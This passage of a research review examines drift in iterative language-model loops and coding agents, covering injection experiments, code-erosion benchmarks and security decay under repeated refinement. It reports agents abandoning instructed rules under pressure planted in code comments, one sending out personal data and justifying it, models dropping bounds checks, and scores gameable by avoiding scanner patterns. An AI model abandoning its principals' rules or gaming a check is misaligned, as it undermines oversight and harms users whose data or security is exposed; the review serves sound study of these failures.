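| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 34.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Full history | 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Full history | 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| Full history | 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The 28% comes from Kaplanski's counts. Of 200 runs, 69 left their original cluster. Of those, 32 stayed in their new cluster, 24 moved on to a third and 13 returned, so 56 of the 200 left without returning. His summary gives about 36%, which is more than the 34.5% that left at all, so that figure probably comes from a different clustering. By either figure, fewer than half the runs left without returning when memory was limited, whereas with full history the share passed half near 400 tokens.

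Kaplanski attributes this to forgetting, since the limited loop drops the injected text after 10 to 15 further steps and the model then drifts back to its earlier subject. The explanation is plausible, but his figures at 400 tokens don't support it well. Just after the injection, the opening, the model's text and the injected text totalled roughly 11,600 characters, so the limited loop still held all of it. Yet at that point twice as many runs had left their cluster with full history as with limited history. Of the runs that left, about 80% were still outside at the end in both versions. The gap therefore arose before memory could matter, perhaps because Kaplanski clustered the two experiments separately. The higher doses can't settle the question either, because he tested limited memory only up to 400 tokens.

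Those higher doses also make the first move almost automatic. The measurement covers the last 4,000 characters, and 1,500 injected tokens fill all of them, so it describes the tester's text and not the model's reaction. By the end of the run, the model has written enough for the measurement to cover its own text again, so the final columns are more informative.

The same problem is clearer with the replace rule, which keeps only the latest output, because the injected text becomes the model's entire next input. In two such loops, one paraphrasing its text and the other summarising and negating it, injection led to disagreement in 94% to 100% of runs. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the injected text for one step and kept the model's own answer as the next input, disagreement fell to between 12% and 32%. This change made much less difference with the append rule, where disagreement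 fell, for example, from 70% to 36% at 200 tokens. Kaplanski compares the replace figures with the append loop's 35% chance rate, but a replace loop may have a different chance rate.

If a false statement gets into the summary that replaces a coding agent's transcript, the agent no longer has the earlier record that could contradict it. Kaplanski makes a similar point about any system that replaces its history with a generated summary or memory record.

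Kaplanski's numbers don't transfer to coding agents. Apart from a partial repetition on gpt-4.1-nano, they come from one small model, and he describes the thresholds as specific to the model, the update rule, the injected text and the measurement method. The loop also has no tests, tools or right answers. Two continuations of a story can end on different subjects without either being wrong, just as two quite different programs can both pass their tests. The 35% is therefore a rate of divergence, not of drift. Kaplanski suggests that researchers apply the same comparison to coding agents by recording which files the agents changed or which tests passed.

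### A rule in the instructions and comments against it

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, made a similar comparison with coding agents. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode. In each run, the agent received 12 requests in random order, each to write part of a small project. The project's instruction file, which OpenCode adds to the start of the model's input, contained a rule the agent had to follow throughout.

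Under one rule, the agent had to send user records to an analytics system without anonymising them. Under another, it had to write test account passwords into the source code, and under a third, it had to rely on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before each payment. Each rule had an opposite version requiring the private or secure option.

In half the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule. Some were friendly tips from a supposed colleague, and others warned about auditors and fines. In the password experiment, a security reviewer's note told developers never to put passwords in the file. The other half had no such comments and served as controls. Every combination of model, rule and condition had ten runs.

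A program searched the code from each step for signs of a violation, such as a missing password. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the agent had broken the rule deliberately.

Pressure had its clearest effect on GPT-5 mini. When comments urged it to repeat the login check, the judge found no deliberate violations at the first step, but by the ninth step all ten runs broke the rule. As with Serval's irrelevant text, a test on a single request would probably have missed the effect. GPT-5 mini never broke the data rule without pressure but broke it almost constantly under pressure, and Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards anonymising the records.

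The agents mostly kept to the versions of the rules that protected privacy and security, even under pressure to break them. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which under pressure sent out personal data it had been told to anonymise and said in its messages that this preserved the data for machine learning.

### Drift without any pressure

The password rule provides the most relevant result for intrinsic stability. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the run went on, although the code contained no arguments against it. The judge did not find these violations deliberate, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction. That makes the violations less interesting for their question about conflicting values, but an agent that increasingly leaves out something it was told to include is drifting, whether or not it means to. The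 rule also served as an anchor, since it stayed at the start of the model's input throughout the run.

The agents may still have left the passwords out on purpose without mentioning it. Developers generally learn not to put passwords in source code, and models have presumably learned the same. The judge saw only the rule, the old file and the changes, so it could miss a decision that the agent did not explain.

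The opposite rule doesn't help much in distinguishing forgetting from a silent preference. It required agents to leave the passwords out, so an agent that forgot the rule would probably comply anyway. The payment rule is more informative because an agent had to add a login check to break it. GPT-5 mini did so under pressure, which forgetting alone can't explain.

It is also unclear why violations increased under pressure. By step 9, the agent has read more comments against the rule, its transcript is longer, and the transcript may contain its own earlier violations. The requests were randomly ordered, so the later ones are unlikely to have been harder, but random ordering doesn't separate these three possible causes. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited. A useful follow-up would restart the agent at step 9 with its earlier violations replaced by compliant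 code and the comments left in place.

Some evidence suggests that earlier behaviour in the transcript matters. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most recent models resisted direct pressure to abandon their goal, but often abandoned it when they continued from the transcript of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Another model wrote that transcript, so it is again a planted history.

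The models that drifted also differed between the two conditions. On the password rule, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted without pressure, while GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted most consistently under pressure. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule when undisturbed. This gives some support to Fang and colleagues' claim that outside perturbation can't measure how a model does on its own. It also suggests that undisturbed runs can't replace outside tests.

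The evidence is limited, however. Only three models were tested, and a step with no violations in ten runs could still have a true violation rate of up to about 26%. Saebo and colleagues point out that the projects were small and the rules somewhat artificial. Some violations under pressure might be good judgement, since a human developer who found a legal notice contradicting the instructions would probably stop and ask. The program counted outright refusals as neither compliance nor violation.

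### A planned test with clean baselines

Neither study measures how a perturbation changes the correctness of an agent's code over a long run. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that could, but they leave it to future work.

The plan is to run GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 50 trials per task under each kind of perturbation and 50 undisturbed runs for comparison. One perturbation would shuffle the passages that the harness retrieves for the model at every step. These passages would come from the agent's own earlier steps, so shuffling would change the order of self-generated input but not its content. The other perturbation would multiply the numbers in tool outputs by a random factor close to 1, with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10%.

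The second perturbation can give the agent false information. If a tool reports an error on line 200, a 5% change points the agent to line 190 or 210. A worse result after that would not necessarily show that the agent's loop was unstable.

Drawing a new shuffle for every trial would be an efficient design. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) explains why for rewritten code. Results on perturbed runs vary because the agent is random and because some versions of the perturbation are harder than others. Let σ² be the variance in the agent's success rate across versions, and ν the average variance between runs on the same version. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the average score is (Kσ² + ν)/R, which is smallest when K is 1.

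The planned score is less satisfactory. It would count how many final outputs differ from those of the undisturbed runs, divided where possible by the size of the perturbation. Undisturbed agents already write different patches for the same bug, so comparing the exact text could find a difference nearly every time and hide the perturbation's effect. Comparing which tests pass would avoid this. The plan is also unclear about whether each task would have 50 undisturbed runs or only one, which would not be enough to estimate how often that task's outputs differ by chance.

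Zhang and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they changed the harness instead of disturbing the run. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks, with two rounds of each combination. The fullest harness checked the agent's work at each step and could roll back mistakes. Moving to it from the simplest harness raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed them by at most 5 points.

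The scores of the two rounds were within a point of each other in all nine combinations, which is unusually little random variation. If about 12% of tasks changed between pass and fail, as in *WatchPoint*, two rounds of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three points, and nine matches this close would be very unlikely. This setup may be more repeatable than most, or the two rounds may make it look more repeatable than it is.

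The planned test is affordable, at less than $3,000. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 cost $22.19 in the harness the test would use, which is 11 to 22 cents per run, depending on whether the figure covers both rounds or one. Running the undisturbed condition, the shuffle and all three noise levels 50 times on each of the 50 tasks would take 12,500 runs.

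## SlopCodeBench: agents that extend their own code

The paired edits in DELEGATE-52 cancelled out, so models never had to build on their own earlier design. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times, always starting from their own code. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality output from a model.) No agent passed every test in any of the 36 problems, and the code became more tangled in about three quarters of the runs. It is much less clear that the tangled code caused the failures, because the later tasks are also bigger.

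### Five versions of a search tool

Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, and the benchmark has 196 in total. At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it produced at the previous checkpoint. The harness deletes the conversation and starts a fresh container, so only the files carry over from the agent's earlier work. The specification describes what the program should accept and output, and leaves the internal structure to the agent. The agent can run its program and write its own tests, but it never sees the benchmark's tests or its score. It can check its work against the specification, which includes a few examples, and the Python interpreter's output.

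One problem, `code_search`, asks for a command-line tool that finds patterns in source files.

| Checkpoint | What the specification adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exact text and regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), in Python files only |
| 2 | JavaScript and C++ files, and rules limited to certain languages |
| 3 | Patterns that follow the structure of the code, with placeholders |
| 4 | Selector rules and automatic fixes |
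| 5 | Go, Rust and Java files |

At the first checkpoint every file is in Python, so an agent can hard-code the extension `.py` and the language name in its search function. That program is correct and short, but at the second checkpoint the agent has to undo this choice or add a branch for each new language. The third checkpoint is harder for any design, because a pattern such as `print($X)` has to match whole pieces of code, which requires a parser for each language.

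The early choice creates the most work at the last checkpoint, which adds three languages. If each of the four rule types has its own branch for each language, the agent has to add twelve branches and find where each one belongs. If the program keeps its language handling in one table, three new entries may be enough. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues print, a single function had grown to 117 lines by this point, with the branches for every rule type inside one loop.

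### Measuring tangled and bulky code

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is 1 for a function without branches and rises by one with most `if` statements and loops. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. These three functions are invented.

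| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only `find_matches` is above the cut-off, so erosion is 72/94, or 0.77. If the function had two fewer branches, its complexity would be 10 and the program's erosion would be zero. Because a small change can greatly alter a small program's score, averages over many programs are more reliable than single scores. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 8 and 12 and other ways of counting size, and none of these changed how erosion related to later results.

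Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once, or duplicate the structure of other lines. A line that does both counts once. The score depends a good deal on the scoring version. Claude Opus 4.6 has a verbosity of 0.32 on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, and 0.44 in the paper, though its erosion scores are nearly the same in both.

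### Fifteen models

Each checkpoint has three main pass criteria. A strict pass requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. An isolated pass excludes tests from earlier checkpoints. A core pass requires only the behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly. The solve rates below, in percent, are for seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
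|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 | $0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 62.8 | $0.72 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 | $0.74 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | $3.17 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | $2.17 | 0.76 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 | $0.34 | 0.73 |

GPT 5.5 got a strict pass at 29 of the 196 checkpoints and an isolated pass at 55. At the 26 checkpoints where it got only an isolated pass, everything new worked but at least one older requirement failed. With strict scoring alone, a mistake at the second checkpoint could make an agent fail every later one, however well it did the new work.

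The two scores don't fully separate inherited failures from new ones. If an older test fails at checkpoint 4, the agent may have just broken that behaviour, or it may have got it wrong at checkpoint 2 and never fixed it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that distinguishes unresolved errors, later regressions and repairs. An old bug can also cause a failure in the isolated score. If `code_search` counts columns wrongly from the start, a new type of rule that reports columns will fail its own tests too.

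Results got worse as the problems went on. The core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. Judging by the published ratios, the isolated rate fell from about 26% to 7%. When an agent crashed or failed partway through a problem, its remaining checkpoints scored zero, which explains some of the decline. But pass rates on the hidden tests that check the new features in more detail fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. If the agents' own code had made all their later work worse, these rates should have fallen further.

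Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7, though a bigger program would have more of them anyway. On a problem called `forge`, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, which multiplied its mass by about 18. The first version used a standard Python library to read the command-line options. The last version handled seven options by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each one instead of using a shared helper. Most of the rise in verbosity also came from duplicated code, which nearly doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns rose only 0.3%.

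Newer models may do better. In October 2026, Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard still had GPT 5.5 in first place and included no later models, although its leaderboards for other benchmarks already included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Among the models tested, code erosion fell over successive OpenAI versions, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but not over Anthropic's, with 0.70 for Opus 4.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

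### Human projects for comparison

Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each, to check whether software in general degrades this way. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. A project's popularity made little difference to the scores. Only 18 of the projects were more verbose than the average agent program, and one of those, Hugging Face's `transformers`, repeats code on purpose because it keeps a separate file for each model architecture.

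The difference in level is large and hard to explain away, although the agents' programs were new and mostly small, while the human projects had been maintained for years. The comparison of rates is much weaker. Erosion rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint for agents and by a median of 0.0053 per sampled commit for people, a ratio of five. But a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the gap between two sampled commits might be a typo fix or a year of work. An average problem has five or six checkpoints, so the agents' total rise was about 0.12. At the human rate, 30 sampled commits would add about 0.15. The ratio therefore depends on what counts as one step, and neither unit is obviously right. The share of cases in which erosion rose is better evidence, at 77% of agent runs but only 53% of the human projects with enough history to measure.

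### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts aimed at code quality. One, called anti-slop, listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and very large functions. The other was an instruction to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. They repeated the prompts at every checkpoint.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Strict %, plain prompt | Strict %, anti-slop |
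|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

The code was much cleaner from the first checkpoint, but it usually kept getting worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Both prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average.

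More specific feedback worked much better. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their functions as they worked, while a control group received a reminder instead. On SlopCodeBench, the reports kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, and agents revisited 87% to 94% of the flagged functions. An outside measurement at each step, which is a kind of anchor, can therefore nearly stop the decay that occurs when agents work from their own code, at least as erosion measures it. But as the invented example showed, an agent can bring the erosion score to zero by splitting its long functions, and code in many small pieces isn't always easier to extend.

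The prompt experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that tangled code causes later failures. GPT 5.5's code was less than half as eroded under the anti-slop prompt, yet it passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Each model had only one run per prompt, so chance may explain some of this, and working on tidiness may leave an agent less effort for the task. Still, cleaner code brought no visible gain in correctness. Erosion was also almost uncorrelated with whether the next checkpoint would succeed (−0.018) and only weakly correlated with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

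### Later checkpoints are also harder

A falling pass rate has at least two possible causes here. The agent's earlier decisions may be hurting its later work, or the later tasks may be harder in themselves. Matching code by its structure in six languages is much harder than searching Python files for text, and even a programmer who inherited a perfect version of the tool would need longer for checkpoint 3 than for checkpoint 1. A longer program also takes more reading.

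To separate the two, an experimenter would have to swap the code. One copy of an agent would start checkpoint 4 from its own files, while another would get the same specification but start from someone else's clean solution that passes the same tests. Any difference between their results would come from the code. Orlanski and colleagues never replace an agent's code with a reference solution in the benchmark because doing so would break the link between early decisions and later decay. That is also why a group with replaced code would be the right control, but they did not run one.

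*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison over long runs. It divided the release histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. In the continuous runs, the agent worked through the milestones in one codebase, building on its own changes. In the independent runs, it started each milestone from the project's real code at that point. Scores were above 80% in the independent runs and at most 38% in the continuous ones. On the library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when runs were independent and 21.1% when they were continuous.

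The difficulty of later milestones doesn't explain why agents did worse and worse in the continuous runs. The independent runs used the same milestones, and agents did about as well on the late ones as on the early ones.

However, the score exaggerates the effect on new work. It is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of required new tests that pass, and precision, which falls when old tests break. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones, its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/68, or 26% (the formula adds one to both counts), and its score is only 42%. A single earlier bug could cause all 50 failures, and Deng and colleagues found that inherited failures made up a growing share of the total as the runs went on. Agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady pace. Recall also fell, though, since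 an average score above 80% requires a recall of at least 67%, and the best recall in the continuous runs was 56%.

Swapping in the project's real code removed the agent's bugs, its untidy code structure and the history of its earlier work all at once, so the gap of more than 40 points can't be attributed to any one of them.

### CodeThread: the same task on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, largely kept bugs from affecting the comparison. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They deleted the bodies of the functions the task concerns and asked an agent to rewrite them from a description. The new code had to pass all the tests for existing behaviour but still fail the tests for the task. The agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from its own code and once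 from the human code. Because both versions passed the same tests, the difference in results should mostly reflect how easy each version was to build on.

All four models attempted 406 of the tasks in both conditions. The published percentages imply these totals.

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −25 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
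| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −25 |

The average loss was 5.5 percentage points. The largest was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which has long edits across several files. Of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 showed a loss, one showed no change and three showed a gain. Some of these differences come from only a few tasks. GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points on FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, comes from two tasks out of 16.

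Each model ran only once per task and condition, so many individual results could have gone the other way by chance. Across all tasks, including those that not every model attempted, models solved the task from only one version in 454 cases, the human's in 292 and the agent's in 162. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if authorship made no difference, even accounting for the models having worked on many of the same tasks. The effect seems real for three of the four models.

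Patel and colleagues checked whether several measures could predict which version would win, the human's or the agent's. The clearest predictor in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For instance, a human function might stop with an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's carries on with an empty value. When the agent's code had a difference of this kind, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Cyclomatic complexity, which erosion is based on, did not help predict the winner, so complexity was mostly not what made the agents' code harder to build on. A language model acting as judge traced the failing test to some difference in the agent's earlier code in 54 of 262 cases, about a fifth. Most of the other failures remain unexplained.

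The design may favour human code. The original developers wrote their fix and its tests for the human version, and a model that saw the project in training might recall a fix that suits that version better. The filter also dropped tasks where the agent's first version already solved the problem, which removed some of the agent's best work. For each model, the comparison on SWE-bench Verified covers only about half of the 441 eligible tasks. The design could also understate the effect of working from agent code, because it tests only two steps. The differences in behaviour usually persisted through the second step, and Patel and colleagues expect them to add up over a longer project, but they did not test this.

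CodeThread also can't show whether agents have more trouble extending their own code than another agent's, because the same model always wrote both steps. If GLM 4.7 struggled equally with code written by Claude, the problem would be with agents' code in general, and a test that supplies such code from outside would detect it.

### Untidy code that behaves the same

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) kept behaviour the same and changed only how tidy the code was. They made six pairs of repositories by having agents degrade a clean one or clean up a messy one, and checked both versions with the same or nearly the same tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then did 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs. Most of the tasks took the agent through the parts of the code that differed most.

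The pass rate did not change, but on clean code the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding untidy code, so the unchanged pass rate does not help their employer. It also agrees with the Delft experiments, where renaming and reordering code did agents little harm. The 8% saving is much smaller than the 2.2-fold rise in cost on SlopCodeBench, which suggests that larger programs and harder features caused most of that rise.

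The effect of the starting code shrinks as the two versions become more alike. It was more than 40 points when the agent's code could contain its own bugs, about 5 points when both versions passed the same tests, and roughly zero when an experimenter had matched their behaviour so that only tidiness differed. These studies used different models, tasks and scores, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they all fit the view that bugs in an agent's earlier code harm its later work far more than untidiness does. If that's right, erosion and verbosity are mainly a problem because they make the code harder for people to read and the agent more expensive to run.

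### A swap with four starting points

SlopCodeBench already has most of what a proper test would need, because its specifications fix the behaviour and its hidden tests can check any solution. At each checkpoint, the same agent could start from four versions of the program:

- its own code, as it left it
- its own code with every failing test repaired
- code by a different model that passes the same tests as the repaired version
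- a clean human solution that also passes them

The difference between the agent's scores when it starts from its own code before and after repair would measure the harm from inherited bugs. If the agent did better with another model's code than with its own repaired code, something about its own code would be hindering it. A further gain with the human solution would suggest weaknesses common to agents' code. The comparison would use the isolated score, because the strict score also counts the failures already present in the unrepaired version. Each starting point would need repeated runs, because effects of about five points, as in CodeThread, are close to the variation between identical rounds on SWE-bench Verified.

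## Repeated refinement and security flaws

SlopCodeBench gave its agents a new specification at every step. In a simpler loop, someone repeatedly asks the model to improve its own program. The program can pass its tests throughout and still become easier to attack. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) found that flaws accumulated in such a loop. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) found that flaws decreased when the model was shown the ones a scanner had found.

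### Ten rounds without feedback

Shukla and colleagues started with ten C and Java programs for security-critical jobs such as checking login tokens and building database queries. Expert reviewers and several scanners, which search code for known patterns of flaws without running it, had found no flaws in them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to improve each program, then used its answer as the input for the next round. They ran each program through ten rounds with each of four kinds of request, which gave 40 chains and 400 versions. They counted the flaws in each version by using scanners and reading the code.

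| Request | Flaws found across ten chains | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Run faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Starting from zero, the count grew by roughly 1.4 flaws per round at first, then 0.7, then 0.4. Growth therefore slowed in the averages from Shukla and colleagues, although they describe an acceleration in later rounds. The averages provide no evidence that existing flaws made the model add new ones faster.

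The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, is hard to interpret. The original programs had no known flaws, so the increase must be measured from a later version, which the paper doesn't identify.

Some of the rise in flaws also comes from the programs growing. Each 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws, and a program with more features has more places for a flaw. The experiment had no control in which GPT-4o added all the features to the original program at once, so it can't show how much harm came from the model working on its own code. The sample is also small, since all 400 versions descend from ten programs, but the statistical model treats them as independent.

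### How a safety check disappears

In one chain, GPT-4o received a memory-handling function and a request for better performance. In the first round it removed the bounds checking. This invented C function shows why that can look like an improvement:

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, size_t room, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len > room) return -1;
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    return 0;
}
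```

The second line rejects names too long for their allotted space. Without it, the function does slightly less work and still passes every test with a name that fits. But copying a 200-byte name into a 64-byte space then overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

The next round starts from the shorter function. If the prompt contains only that version, nothing in it shows that a check ever existed, and another request for speed gives the model little reason to add one. In the real chain, GPT-4o then introduced unsafe memory reuse by round 3 and a custom memory pool with several serious bugs by round 7.

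Requests for more security can add flaws too. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) describes models that tried to validate user input with a regular expression but wrote one so inefficient that it was itself a known type of weakness. In Shukla and colleagues' security chains, about a fifth of the flaws were errors in cryptography, often because GPT-4o had replaced a standard library call with its own code.

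### Ninety-six more chains

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop on 24 programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of the same four kinds of request, giving 96 chains. In 43.7% of the chains, the scanner Semgrep found more flaws at the end than at the start. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to harden the program against attack.

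The rates by request are uncertain. With 24 chains per request, 28.6% would be 6.9 chains, which isn't a whole number, and the four rates average 41.0%, not 43.7%. Chen and colleagues must have calculated them on a different set of chains. The measure also ignores the size of a change and doesn't weigh the chains that improved against those that got worse.

The results for three other models cover only critical and high-severity flaws. The share of chains that ended worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which included minor flaws. Over ten rounds, the average number of scanner-detected serious flaws per chain changed little, by +0.13, −0.01 and −0.13 respectively.

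### Three rounds with a scanner's report

Datta and colleagues had five open models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, write programs for 1,404 requests in eight languages. A scanner called the Insecure Code Detector checked each program. They then told the model three times to remove the problems, each time supplying its earlier attempts, the types of weakness the scanner had found and short hints.

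| Model | Secure at first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Codestral-22B | 71.9% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 71.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 69.6% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.5% |

On average, the share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs, and by the third round about 1% to 2% of programs went from secure to insecure.

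The same scanner supplied the feedback and the score, so a model could raise its score by avoiding the patterns the scanner flags. Nobody tested whether the programs still worked, so a model that deleted a risky feature would have got credit for a repair. Datta and colleagues also counted incomplete programs as insecure, so some of the gain may come from models finishing their code on a second attempt.

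*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives reason to take the first concern seriously. It compares ways of improving code on four models, with the same number of model calls for each method. Revising code in a loop with a scanner's feedback beat choosing the best of several independent attempts only on the scanner's own counts. A language model acting as judge rated the code from these loops lower for all four models.

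### Why the results point in opposite directions

| | Shukla and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 10 with no known flaws | 24 with defences in place | 1,404 by the models, about 29% insecure |
| Feedback on the last version | None | None | Scanner's findings |
| How flaws are detected | Scanners and human review | One scanner | The scanner that gives the feedback |
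| Functional tests | No results reported | Supplied with the programs, but don't block changes | None |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The number of rounds explains little, because the flaws in the first study and the gains in the third both appeared early. The starting programs matter more, since a set of programs with many flaws leaves plenty to repair and a flawless program can only stay the same or get worse.

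The same loop could produce both results, depending on how many programs are insecure at the start. In its first round, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired roughly 30% of its insecure programs and made about 1% of its secure ones insecure. If those rates stayed constant, about 3% of programs would be insecure in the long run. The insecure share would rise to that level in a study that began with only secure programs, which would look like decay, and fall to it in a study that began with 27% insecure, which would look like improvement.

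That can't be the whole explanation, since 3% is far below the six flaws per program that Shukla and colleagues found. The requests and the feedback must account for much of the rest. Datta and colleagues named a flaw and asked the model to remove it, whereas most of the other requests were for speed or features. Requests for security did the least harm in both GPT-4o studies, but flaws still accumulated, so asking for security doesn't seem to be a substitute for telling the model what is wrong.

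### Later models

GPT-4o and the five open models are much less capable than the models that coding agents use in late 2026. No one seems to have directly repeated the ten-round loop on a 2026 model.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) is modelled on Shukla and colleagues' study but uses models available in December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. The models wrote Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure, and received a scanner's reports for up to five rounds. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% by round 4, then fell to 82.6%. Agyekum and Santos attribute the drop to repairs that broke something else, but it could also have happened because easier cases left the loop once they passed every check.

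In 5.2% of rounds, a check that had passed outright before the round failed outright after it. Including checks that failed for only some parts of a configuration raises the figure to 24.8%. Rounds with such breakage changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. The feedback listed what was wrong but not which checks already passed, so the models had no warning about what a large rewrite might break.

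Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested somewhat newer models by running the programs they wrote. Each task was given either in one request or in three steps. Of Claude Opus 4's working programs, 20% were insecure after a single request, 32% when features were added step by step, and 19% when the steps included a request to restructure the code. For GPT-5, the figures were 17%, 25% and 19%. This fits the finding that adding features does the most harm, and suggests that a request to restructure code may do very little harm. But fewer programs worked after three steps, so the groups aren't fully comparable.

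### Checks outside the model

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to check each new version of the program rather than rely on the prompt. Their framework lists the parts of the program that protect it, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects any version that lacks an essential one. A version must also pass the tests, stay within a limit on changed lines and trigger no new serious warnings from the scanner. After a rejection, either the model gets a report and tries again, or the framework keeps the previous version.

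The list covers changes that scanners can miss. Asked to simplify a program, a model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. Semgrep reported nothing new because the remaining code still passed its database queries in a safe form. Those safe queries also mean that the deletion may not have made the program exploitable, so the framework sometimes prevents only the loss of a second line of defence.

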